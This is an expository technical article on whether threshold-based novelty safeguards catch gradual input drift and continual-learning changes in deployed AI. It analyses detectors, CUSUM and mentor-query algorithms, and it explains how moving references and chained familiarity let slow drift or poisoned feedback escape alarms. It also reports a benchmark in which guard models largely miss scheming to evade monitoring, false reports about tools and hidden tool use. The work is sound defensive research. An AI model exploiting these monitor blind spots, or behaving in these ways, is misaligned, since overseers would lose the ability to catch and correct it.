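# Gradual drift and continual learning: can safeguards triggered by novelty notice slow change?

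## What a novelty trigger is and how change accumulates

A shift-triggered safeguard is a protective action that starts only when a measure of change passes a threshold, such as an alarm, a halt, a fresh assessment or handing a case to a person. Engineers attach such triggers to machine-learning systems because a system can go badly wrong on an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning an input unlike those in its training and tests. Hong (2026) points out in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* that real sensors seldom fail suddenly, as when a camera breaks, and instead degrade gradually, as when a camera fogs over or a laser scanner's calibration drifts. A safeguard that waits for something new may never act if each day differs only a little from the day before. People who rely on it to tell them when to step in could then lose the ability to correct, restrain or shut down an AI system without any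 alarm.

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain adds an assistant to its website in January, built on a language model (a neural network that produces text). Most customers ask about refills, opening hours or whether two common medicines mix. About 4% ask about a new kind of weight-loss injection. That share rises by half a percentage point a week, but nobody at the chain remarks on it because the share normally varies by about two points. By the end of December it reaches 30%. Every Sunday night, an automatic update trains the model a little further on the week's best-rated conversations. This slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. After 52 updates, the model differs slightly from the one the chain tested. The chain has a safeguard that sends a pharmacist any request that is too unfamiliar.

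### The four pieces

A novelty trigger consists of a score, a reference, a threshold and an action. The reference R is the data or model version with which the trigger compares the present input x (or batch of inputs, or model version). The score s(x, R) measures how far the two differ. The safeguard acts only when s(x, R) > τ, where τ is the threshold.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, describe a system in which all four are easy to point to. A classifier estimates from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature at which the water can harm migrating salmon. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

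d(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average of the training data and Σ their covariance matrix. A departure from the average counts for more when it runs in a direction in which the data seldom vary. The reference is the training data, 1,086 days from before 2011. The threshold is the distance that 95% of those days stay within. When a new day falls outside it, the system stops trusting its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong and sets that risk to at least one half.

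Yu and colleagues assume, for illustration, a loss of 100 units for a missed hot day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review by an expert. When the risk of a hot day is one half, an automatic answer has an expected loss of at least 1.5 units. Review by a reliable expert has a smaller expected loss, so the case goes to review.

The choice of 95% also roughly determines the trigger's false-alarm rate. When nothing has changed, the trigger fires on about one day in twenty. A lower threshold would catch smaller departures but would also send the expert more ordinary days.

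A trigger can also monitor a system's outputs. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) compares each chatbot answer with a reference answer, sampled at deployment, that fits the role the operator intended. It converts both answers into embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that represent their meaning, and uses the cosine distance between them (one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors) as the score. Answers that score above a threshold go to review rather than being blocked, because legitimate answers also vary.

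The river system and the chatbot both use a fixed reference, which stays the same until a person deliberately replaces it. Other designs use a moving reference, which is updated automatically from recent data or from the latest model version. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of methods for monitoring streams of data, breaks a typical detector into stages. The detector collects a window of recent data and usually a reference window, summarises each (for example, by counting how many data points fall into each of a set of bins), computes how much the summaries differ, and puts the result on a common scale. That scale is often a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. The reference window can stay where it is, or it can slide along behind the stream, dropping old data as new data arrive. The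 pharmacy chain could compare this week's requests with January's (a fixed reference) or with last week's (a moving one), and either arrangement could be called a drift monitor.

Proposals differ on what a system should do once the threshold is crossed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, proposes asking a human or falling back on cautious behaviour. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has a lightweight monitor read everything and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable one that takes more resources to run. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) considers a yes-or-no signal insufficient and adds a layer of decision support. The people available to respond are scarce. For robots, *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that overcautious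 deferral can overwhelm operators and slow everything down, which is one reason designers can't simply set the threshold close to zero.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add another possible response, which is to update the model itself. If an alarm about changing requests triggers retraining, the system changes as well as the inputs, and somebody then has to decide whether the old reference still applies.

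### Why training is not enough

The argument for a trigger is that training shapes behaviour for situations like those in the training data and gives little assurance about others. In safety engineering terms, according to Hodge and colleagues, a safety claim holds only within an "operational design domain", the range of conditions that the designers assumed, and somebody has to know when the system has left it. A system's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it has. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which do very badly on noisy ones but often remain highly confident in their mistakes. It also describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that learned its job on factory floors and brings the same harsh chemicals into an office.

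A system can also keep its skill but apply it to the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *AI Deception* (2025) credits the standard demonstration, which uses simple games, to Di Langosco and colleagues (2022). *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how agents learned to play CoinRun, an obstacle game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so nothing in training separated getting the coin from going right. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agents still cleared the obstacles competently, but they ran past the coin to the end of the level. Similarly, agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

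*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines this formally. A level distinguishes the true goal from a proxy if pursuing the proxy there does badly by the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with α < β. The dangerous case has α close to zero and β close to one. The definition doesn't specify how the share rises from α to β, which could happen in a single jump or by half a percentage point a week.

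*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has the same gap. It models the problem as one training distribution p₀ and one deployment distribution p*, and mentions continuing drift as an alternative but sets it aside for simplicity. That was reasonable in a research agenda, but a safeguard that works for a single shift from p₀ to p* may not work when p* keeps changing.

### Kinds of drift

Hinder and colleagues describe a moving p* by giving each time t its own data distribution D_t. Drift occurs if there is a nonzero probability that two randomly chosen moments have different distributions. The distribution changes at one moment in abrupt drift and smoothly over an interval in what they call incremental drift. They reserve "gradual" for a transition period in which old and new kinds of data both arrive, with probabilities that shift over time. They also list recurring drift, such as seasonal change.

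From here on, "gradual drift" is used more broadly to mean change made of steps that are each small compared with ordinary variation but add up. If ordinary variation has size σ and there are T steps of size δ in the same direction, then δ is well below σ while Tδ is well above it. At the pharmacy, δ is 0.5 points, σ is about 2 points and T is 52. Each weekly step is about a quarter of ordinary variation, and the year's total of 26 points is about thirteen times ordinary variation.

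This covers both slow patterns in the survey, but the difference between them matters for triggers. At the pharmacy, the proportions of different requests change. Customers may ask about the injection in the same words in January and December, but less often in January. In the other pattern, the requests themselves change, as they would if customers phrased every request a little differently each month.

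Drift also differs in what changes. Input drift is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, whether or not the right responses change. Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), the right response y to a given input x. Suppose that in June the regulator halves the maximum dose of the injection. Customers keep asking the same questions as in May, but an answer that was correct then is now dangerous. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, inputs can look familiar when the conditions of prediction are not.

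The literature's terms for drift are inconsistent. Hinder and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data, and report that others call a change in p(y|x) "real" drift and a change in p(x) "virtual" drift. Hodge and colleagues use "covariate shift" for a change in p(x) alone and "concept shift" for a change in p(y|x) alone. A product that advertises concept-drift detection may therefore monitor only the inputs.

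### Change in the inputs, change in the system

The assistant itself can also change. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) uses "model drift" for gradual or hostile changes that alter how an application behaves over time. The causes it lists include shifting inputs, which come from outside, and updates from user feedback, a refreshed search index or a supplier's new component, which change the system itself. According to the paper, an attacker who poisons the feedback can steer a system progressively, which means the attacker may choose the size of the steps.

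*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system's output with a distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state. In a frozen system, z stays fixed, so only a change in x can change the behaviour. In a system with continual learning, which keeps learning after release, z also changes, so the same question can get a different answer later.

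They distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the change is kept:

- **Within a session.** The model's earlier exchanges with a user affect its later answers, and the effect disappears when the session ends. Every long conversation with a chatbot works like this.
- **Through an external store.** The system writes notes, files or records of skills that it can consult in later sessions, while the weights stay as they were. The pharmacy's assistant might keep a file of explanations that customers found helpful.
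- **Through the parameters.** Experience changes the weights themselves, or the way in which the system's parts connect, and the change persists. When this happens to the weights of a system in use it is online updating, as on the pharmacy's Sunday nights.

A system can combine the levels, and each can serve one user or all users. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the first two levels as already widely used, and changes to the weights after release as a subject of research. They exclude new versions that a provider chooses to release, because those changes aren't automatic. That distinction matters less here, because small deliberate releases can add up over a year just as small automatic changes can.

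Developers have reasons to want systems that keep learning after deployment. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) traces how the field has widened from changing weights to changing memories, skill libraries and other parts around the model. *Position* (2026) argues for deployed systems that never stop learning, in contrast to the practice of training a system, freezing it and retraining it occasionally. It argues that a system should keep using a signal of how well it is doing for as long as it receives one.

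Many alignment and evaluation techniques assume a single static base model, according to the abstract of the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025). Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a similar problem with monitors that run after release. Developers calibrate these monitors on the released version, so one that reads a model's written reasoning for warning signs may flag things the system has since learned to handle, or miss failures that arise as its reasoning changes. The researchers recommend that evaluators track a system's behaviour over time instead of testing one snapshot.

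Changes in the inputs and in the system can also reinforce each other. If the assistant becomes good at answering questions about injections, more customers ask them, and Sunday's training data then contain more of them. A trigger that checks only requests, or only weights, monitors only half of this loop.

### The claim to be tested

The strong form of the claim is that no safeguard triggered by a threshold can detect gradual drift. The argument is that the threshold must be set above ordinary variation, or the pharmacists would get too many false alarms. Each step of gradual drift is smaller than ordinary variation, so no step crosses the threshold, and the safeguard doesn't trigger all year.

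In the weak form of the claim, only some designs miss gradual drift, depending on the score and the reference. This is much easier to defend than the strong form, which covers every possible design, so that a single one that dependably fires on gradual drift would refute it. The weak form could still be worrying if the designs people install are the ones that miss slow change.

"Detect" needs a careful definition in both. A trigger that fires every morning would catch every drift but be useless, which is why Hinder and colleagues require a valid detector to be more likely to fire when there is drift than when there is none. Timing also matters, because an alarm in December is of little help to a customer who got a wrong dose in July. Hong therefore asks how fast a drift must be before a detector fires, and what determines that rate. A fair comparison between designs would hold the false-alarm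 rate equal and check whether the alarm comes before the damage.

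## Triggers that judge each input by itself

The pharmacy's safeguard, the simplest kind, judges each request by itself and keeps no record of earlier ones. Whether it responds to slow change depends on what the score measures and what counts as familiar.

### From text to a score

Yu and colleagues could apply the Mahalanobis distance directly to their river data because those data were already numbers. For text, designers usually apply the same formula to a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. They calculate μ and Σ from the activations for many familiar texts.

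Another common score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads a text as N tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a probability pᵢ, given the tokens before it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had guessed each token from 20 equally likely options. Unfamiliar text tends to have higher perplexity.

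As in the river system, designers set the cut-off for either score so that only a chosen share of familiar texts, such as 1%, exceeds it.

### What slow drift does to the alarms

Suppose that the scores of familiar requests follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the cut-off lies 2 above their mean. The mean then rises by 0.01 a day, a hundredth of the standard deviation. On day t the trigger flags a share

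1 − Φ(2 − 0.01t)

of the requests, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Day | Share flagged | Alarms per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 50 | 6.7% | 67 |
| 100 | 15.9% | 159 |
| 200 | 50% | 500 |

So the argument for the strong claim fails here. It compares the size of each step with the threshold, but this trigger compares each request with a fixed reference, so the steps add up. By day 200, half of all requests go to a pharmacist.

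Still, no single alarm reveals the drift. An alarm on day 100, like one on day 0, shows only that one request scored above the cut-off, and about one in seven of the alarms on day 100 would have occurred without any drift. Comparing one day with the next doesn't help much either. With 1,000 requests a day, the expected number of alarms grows by at most about 4 a day, while chance alone moves the count by 5 to 16. To detect the rise, someone has to count alarms over weeks or run a test that pools evidence over time.

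The pharmacists might notice first, since their workload nearly triples by day 50. But a manager who mistook the extra alarms for false ones could raise the cut-off from 2 to 2.5, which would bring the share of requests sent to pharmacists back to 2.3% and hide the drift up to that point. Even with the cut-off at 2, 84% of requests still get an automatic answer on day 100, so the trigger lets through most of what has changed.

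The pharmacy's own drift is harder to catch because the requests keep their wording and only their proportions change. Suppose a fraction w of requests are about the injection, and the trigger flags a fraction a of those and a fraction b of the rest. The share of all requests flagged is then wa + (1 − w)b. If a is 10% and b is 2%, this share rises from 2.3% in January, when w is 4%, to 4.4% in December, when w is 30%. Individual requests are no stranger in December than in January, so a and b stay the same, and the share flagged can't rise above 10% even if every request is about the injection.

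### How much real detectors catch

We can estimate a and b for real failures of language models from a benchmark in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). It tests guard models, which are classifiers that read a conversation and estimate how likely it is to be unsafe. Developers have trained the available guard models on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations, leaving out certain known failures to use as seven test sets. As a check, they had a language model search samples of the training data for the omitted failures, and it usually found matches in less than 1% of conversations.

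They tried four ways of adding a signal of novelty:

- **Disagreement in an ensemble.** They trained five guard models and used the highest of the five scores, on the theory that the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations.
- **Perplexity.** They trained a language model on the safe conversations and measured how badly it predicted new ones.
- **Mahalanobis distance.** They measured it on activations from the last layer of the guard model.
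- **Stated uncertainty.** They prompted a model trained to follow instructions to rate its own certainty about whether a conversation was acceptable.

They combined a guard model with a detector by taking a weighted sum of their scores, S_guard + λ·S_OOD. They used the largest λ that did not reduce the guard's recall (the share of unsafe conversations it flags) on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They set every cut-off to flag 1% of safe, familiar conversations. The results below are for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

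| Test set | Guard alone | Guard, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to evade monitoring | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| False reports about software tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

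In the paper's headline result, Mahalanobis distance alone raises average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%, and adding perplexity raises it to 45.7%. These averages cover eight sets, one of which contains familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, and the monitors catch about 91% of those. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall rises from 31% to 39%, so about three in five unfamiliar failures still go undetected. The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard because its members' outputs were highly correlated. Stated uncertainty raised the eight-set average to 41.2%.

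With these figures, the formula for changing proportions gives very different results for extreme flattery and insecure code. If extreme flattery grew from nothing to a tenth of otherwise familiar traffic, the alarm share would rise from 1% to 6.9%, which anyone counting alarms could notice. If insecure code spread instead, alarms would become slightly rarer, because the combined monitor flags 0.6% of insecure code and 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

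Feng and colleagues examined why the scores fail on some sets. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a lie of only a few tokens about a tool barely changes it. Mahalanobis distance is limited by what the activations contain. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line in activation space, running from safe to unsafe, and the distance helped least with failures that fell along that line. A network can also drop distinctions that made no difference in its training, and drift along one of these doesn't change the score at all, however far it goes.

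Results on ordinary text are just as uneven. *AP-OOD* (2026) tests perplexity and Mahalanobis distance on a small language model with five kinds of unfamiliar text. Both scores separated Twitter posts from familiar text almost perfectly, but neither did much better than chance on a collection of reports. On average, a cut-off that caught 95% of the unfamiliar text would also have flagged 59% of the familiar text with perplexity and 76% with Mahalanobis distance.

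Larger models may help. In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters plus both detectors slightly outperformed a guard with 32 billion parameters and no detectors (36.7% against 36.0%). Feng and colleagues expect the improvement with size to continue. But in the Gemma family, the score of the guard with both detectors fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the largest model with unsuitable settings, which is plausible but untested.

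The benchmark doesn't test gradual change. Its test sets are fixed and separate, with no sequence in which familiar conversations become unfamiliar step by step. Its recall figures are best read as measuring detection at the end of a drift, when the inputs are already unlike the training data. A detector that misses most insecure code at that point is unlikely to have caught it earlier.

### Asking a mentor

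Another line of work starts from the response instead of the detector. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can put questions to a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI system. The agent starts with no knowledge and receives a sequence of T inputs, each a point in a space of n dimensions. It keeps a set X of inputs that the mentor has answered, with the answers. For each input, the algorithm does the following:

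1. A standard learning method called Hedge proposes an action. Hedge keeps a weight for every policy the mentor might be following and lowers the weights of policies that turn out wrong. To keep the weights up to date, the agent also asks the mentor about a random sample of inputs.
2. The agent finds the nearest input in X for which the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If that input is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action. If not, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and adds the input and the answer to X.

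The main assumption is "local generalisation": an action that the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. Let μₜ(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, when the agent takes action y on input x at time t. If π(x) is the mentor's action, then for some constant L

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Using the answer for an input 0.1 away therefore adds at most 0.1L to the risk. Hedge makes mistakes rare, and asking questions limits the harm from those that remain.

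The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. Plaut and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the mentor's product and the agent's shrinks to zero as T grows, roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and that the share of steps at which the agent asks a question also goes to zero. In one version of the theorem, an adversary may choose every input based on everything that has happened so far. This includes drift at any speed, so in theory the algorithm is a counterexample to the strong claim, at least for input drift.

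### The chain of near neighbours

The rule for what enters X protects this agent. Suppose a request counts as familiar if it lies within 0.5 of something in the familiar set, and each day's requests lie 0.4 further along a line than the previous day's.

A detector that adds every accepted request to its familiar set never raises an alarm, because each day's requests are within 0.5 of the previous day's. By day 100 the requests are 40 units from where they began, which is eighty times the tolerance. The agent may still be using an answer from day 0, for which local generalisation now allows an added risk of up to 40L.

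If only answered requests count as familiar, the agent does not ask on day 1, but it asks on day 2 because that day's request is 0.8 from the last one answered. It keeps asking every second day while the drift lasts, and it never reuses an answer from a request more than 0.5 away.

There is a practical reason to add accepted inputs automatically. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, point out that most monitored processes change for innocent reasons, as network traffic does with the time of day, so a detector that never updates would go out of date. They analyse detectors that measure distance from the average of past data. An update with a new point x moves the average c to

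c′ = c + (1/n)(x − c),

where n is here the number of points in memory. If n stays fixed, the average can move in proportion to the number of accepted points. If the detector remembers everything, n grows and the movement slows greatly, but the detector then also adapts slowly to legitimate change. Full memory gives no such protection to a detector that looks for the nearest neighbour, because only the latest link in the chain matters.

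The benchmark of Feng and colleagues shows that a few examples can make a new kind of input familiar to a detector. Their guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, it flagged 7.6%, and its recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. This is useful when a developer has checked the 20 examples, but an automatic update could make an unsafe kind of conversation familiar just as quickly.

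### The price in questions

The safer rule takes up the mentor's time. In the follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent whose actions also determine which situations it meets later. The number of questions it asks over T steps in n dimensions grows at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which they describe as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. Ignoring constants, over a million steps the bound allows questions on 10% of steps in two dimensions, 53% in ten and 93% in a hundred. In ten dimensions, the allowed share would fall to 10% only after 10²² steps.

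The activations of a language model usually have thousands of dimensions, so the bound by itself guarantees almost nothing for them. But it describes the worst case, and real inputs may occupy a small part of the space. Plaut and colleagues also suggest that starting the agent with a set of existing data could substantially reduce the number of questions. Drift has the opposite effect, because one term in the bound is the spread of the inputs raised to the power n. A drift that doubles the spread in ten dimensions multiplies that term by 1,024. An overworked mentor may then be tempted to let the system accept some inputs by itself, which would restore the chain.

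### Where the guarantee fails

Some restriction on what the mentor might do is unavoidable. In the 2024 paper's impossibility result, the inputs fall into many small sections, and learning the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in another. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess only slightly lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, but these chances multiply across steps. With 100 sections and L = 1, a wrong guess lowers the chance by a quarter of a percentage point on average. An agent that guesses wrong on 5,000 out of 10,000 steps then has about four chances in a million of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The positive theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn.

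The agent must also measure distance correctly. The follow-up gives the example of spots on X-rays, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm look nearly identical. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the two spots should be far apart, but a distance based on size alone would place them close together. Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. The benchmark results suggest that existing detectors are far from perfect.

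Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let agents ask for help in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Asking for help consistently improved the agents' performance, but methods that relied on an agent's internal state triggered requests only after the agent had made mistakes. The agents' internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, so moving the coin, whether suddenly or gradually, would hardly change a distance computed from that state.

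A system that updates its own weights has a related problem. If the pharmacy used the assistant's activations to measure the distance between requests, each Sunday's training would change those distances. A request that was far from all previously answered requests in May could be close to one of them in June, even if its wording stayed the same.

Finally, both theorems assume that the mentor's policy never changes, which excludes concept drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts who change. After the regulator halves the maximum dose of the injection in June, a pharmacist would answer an old question differently. But the assistant has the same question stored with its May answer, so the distance between the new question and the stored one is zero, and the assistant would ask again only through an occasional random query.

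## Triggers that compare recent data with a reference

A single unfamiliar request can't reveal a drift, so designers also build triggers that pool many inputs and compare them with a reference. Hong asked how fast a drift must be before a detector fires. For the simplest of these triggers, that question has an exact answer, which depends mainly on whether the reference stays fixed.

Suppose a trigger monitors one number x(t), such as the share of this week's requests that concern the weight-loss injection. In the formulas below, values are in standard deviations of ordinary variation, and random variation is independent from one step to the next.

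### A reference that follows the data

A simple moving reference is the average in Kloft and Laskov's detector with a fixed memory, written here with a in place of 1/n:

b(t) = (1 − a)·b(t − 1) + a·x(t),

where a, a number between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the average forgets old data. With a = 0.01, it depends mostly on the last few hundred inputs. The trigger compares each new input with the average so far and fires if the gap d(t) = x(t) − b(t − 1) exceeds a threshold T.

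Now let the inputs rise by v per step. At each step the input moves v further away, and the average closes a fraction a of the gap:

d(t + 1) = (1 − a)·d(t) + v.

The gap stops growing when these two movements cancel out, which happens at d = v/a. If v is less than aT, the gap therefore stays below the threshold on average, however long the drift lasts. With a = 0.01, T = 3 and v = 0.02, the gap settles at 2:

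| Steps | Distance the inputs have travelled | Gap between input and average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.0 |

This rule is only approximate when inputs vary randomly. If single inputs vary with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 2 makes the trigger fire on about 16% of steps, compared with 0.14% when nothing has changed, an increase that anyone counting alarms would notice. But at v = 0.001 the gap settles at 0.1, and the alarm rate rises only from about 0.14% to 0.19% of steps. The rate stays there while the inputs drift 20 standard deviations over 20,000 steps. Smoothing the inputs to avoid false alarms, while keeping the same threshold, also removes most of these chance alarms.

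Reducing a helps because the average then lags further behind. Halving a to 0.005 doubles the first gap to 4, which is above the threshold. But for any a above zero, some drift is slow enough to stay below aT. At a = 0, the average never moves, so the reference is fixed.

The drift can still be recovered from the average's updates. Each update moves the average by a·d(t), so the sum of all the gaps, multiplied by a, is the distance the average has moved since the start. In the example, this is about 18 standard deviations after 1,000 steps. A trigger that kept this sum would detect the drift, but this would amount to comparing the current average with b(0), which is a fixed reference.

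According to Hinder and colleagues, many drift detectors estimate the rate of change and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The steady gap v/a is such an estimate because it depends on how fast the inputs are moving, not on how far they have moved.

### Two adjacent windows

Another common design compares the mean of the latest w inputs with the mean of the w inputs before them. The centres of the two windows are w steps apart, so a steady drift separates the means by vw. Random variation gives the difference a standard deviation of √(2/w). If the trigger fires at z of these standard deviations, the average difference reaches the threshold only if

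vw > z√(2/w), or equivalently v > z√2 / w^1.5.

With z = 3 and w = 100, the slowest detectable drift is about 0.0042 standard deviations per step. Windows ten times as long can detect drift about 32 times slower, but they take longer to fill and dilute a sudden change with older data. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) likewise report in their survey, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, that small windows suit sudden drift but may miss gradual change, while large ones may miss rapid drift.

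The pharmacy's ordinary variation is about 2 percentage points. With z = 3, comparing this week with last week would detect only a rise of at least about 8.5 points a week, and the actual rise is 0.5. Four-week windows would lower the limit to 1.1 points a week, and seven-week windows to 0.46, just low enough to detect the drift. A chain that chose monthly windows because its managers meet monthly would probably miss the drift for much of the year.

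Drift slower than the limit can still set off an alarm, because chance can push a small difference over the threshold. With w = 100, a drift at a tenth of the limiting speed raises the chance of an alarm from 0.13% to 0.35% per comparison. If the trigger makes a fresh comparison every 200 steps, the first alarm takes about 58,000 steps on average, and by then the inputs have moved 24 standard deviations. An operator would have little reason to treat that alarm differently from a false one. A developer who tests each new version of a model only against the previous one has a similar problem.

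### Adding up small departures

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a fixed reference and adds up departures from it. In its simplest form,

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − μ₀ − k),

where μ₀ is the mean of the reference data and k is a small allowance. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. While nothing has changed, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. If the mean rises by 0.5 and k is 0.25, the sum grows by about 0.25 per step and reaches a threshold of 5 after roughly 20 steps, although few of the individual inputs look unusual.

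A more general form replaces the departure with a log-likelihood ratio, log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)), where p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of the data before and after the change. The ratio measures how much better the input fits p₁ than p₀. The test sums these ratios from every possible starting point and uses the largest sum. For normally distributed inputs whose mean has moved by m standard deviations, each input adds m²/2 on average, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations adds only 0.005 per input on average, but the total keeps growing.

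Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, work out how quickly a test can detect a change when the data keep changing afterwards. Let g(n) be the total evidence expected after n steps, and let f be the false-alarm rate, defined as one divided by the average time to a false alarm. As f approaches zero, the shortest achievable worst-case delay is, to first order, the time at which

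g(n) = |log f|.

They prove that no test can do better and that a form of CUSUM achieves this delay. The evidence required is proportional to the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so cutting the false alarm rate from one in 1,000 steps to one in 10,000 raises the required evidence by only a third.

### How late and how far

Their worked examples have means that grow exponentially or fade away, but the theorem also applies to a linear drift of c per step. After i steps the mean has moved by ci, so that step adds c²i²/2 to the evidence. Adding these contributions gives

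g(n) ≈ c²n³/6.

Setting this equal to |log f| gives the delay and the displacement at detection:

delay ≈ (6|log f| / c²)^(1/3)

displacement ≈ (6c|log f|)^(1/3).

The table uses f = 0.0001, which means one false alarm per 10,000 steps on average. The last column gives the steady gap for the moving average with a = 0.01.

| Drift per step | CUSUM's delay in steps | Displacement at detection | Steady gap from moving average |
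|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 381 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 1,768 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 3, the moving average reliably detects only the fastest of these drifts. CUSUM detects all four. It takes about 4.6 times as long to detect a drift that is ten times slower, but by then the data have moved less than half as far, because the test receives more inputs at each small displacement.

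At the pharmacy, c is 0.25 standard deviations per week. If the chain accepts one false alarm in ten years, the formula predicts an alarm after about eight weeks, in early March. By then the share of requests about the injection has risen from 4% to about 8%, and most of the drift is still to come. So the strong claim also fails for triggers that pool data, if the theorem's assumptions hold.

These figures are first-order approximations. The theorem describes the limit of very rare false alarms, so actual delays at f = 0.0001 may differ noticeably, especially when the delay is only a few steps. The calculation also assumes that the slope c is known in advance. For an unknown slope, Liang and colleagues use a version of CUSUM that tries a range of slopes and keeps the one that best fits the data. It has the same first-order delay, and in their simulations it did nearly as well as a test using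 the correct slope.

The test also requires the data's distribution before the change to be known and stable. The main proofs assume independent observations, although the paper outlines an extension to dependent data. If ordinary weeks differ in ways the reference doesn't describe, the test adds up those differences as if they were evidence of drift.

Evidence must also accumulate faster than log n. Suppose the inputs jump by one standard deviation and then drift back, so that after n steps they are displaced by 1/√n standard deviations. Each step adds 1/(2n) to the evidence, so the total is about half of log n. The total would take 100 million steps to reach |log f|, while false alarms would come every 10,000 steps on average. Linear drift away from the reference easily meets the condition because each step adds more evidence than the last.

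The test can add up evidence from only a limited window of recent observations and still compare each one with the same fixed reference, p₀. Liang and colleagues require a window at least as long as the expected delay. In their simulations of exponential growth, a window of 12 observations did almost as well as one of 100, even though it was shorter than the expected delay. When the change faded over time, short windows did clearly worse.

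They also tried the method on Covid-19 cases in New York City, Wayne County in Michigan and Hamilton County in Ohio. They estimated the reference from 20 days of fairly flat case numbers, ending on 14 June 2021. From the next day they monitored new cases with f set to 0.001, and the test clearly crossed its threshold in all three places around late July. If they had updated the reference every day from the latest 20 days, the reference would have risen with the wave.

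### Between fixed and moving

Other detectors update their reference, but not in the same way at every step. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) describes a detector that uses a moving average to estimate a classifier's current error rate. The basic version compares this average with a reference, which is a known error rate from before the change. Under steady drift, the average lags a few steps behind the inputs, but its distance from the fixed reference keeps growing, so the chart eventually fires.

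The earlier error rate is usually unknown, so Ross and colleagues estimate it from the average of all the data so far. This reference also moves, but more slowly than the data. If the inputs drift at a constant speed v from the first observation, then after t steps they have moved vt and their average has moved vt/2, so the gap between them grows at half the speed of the drift. A long stable period before the drift would make the average lag even more.

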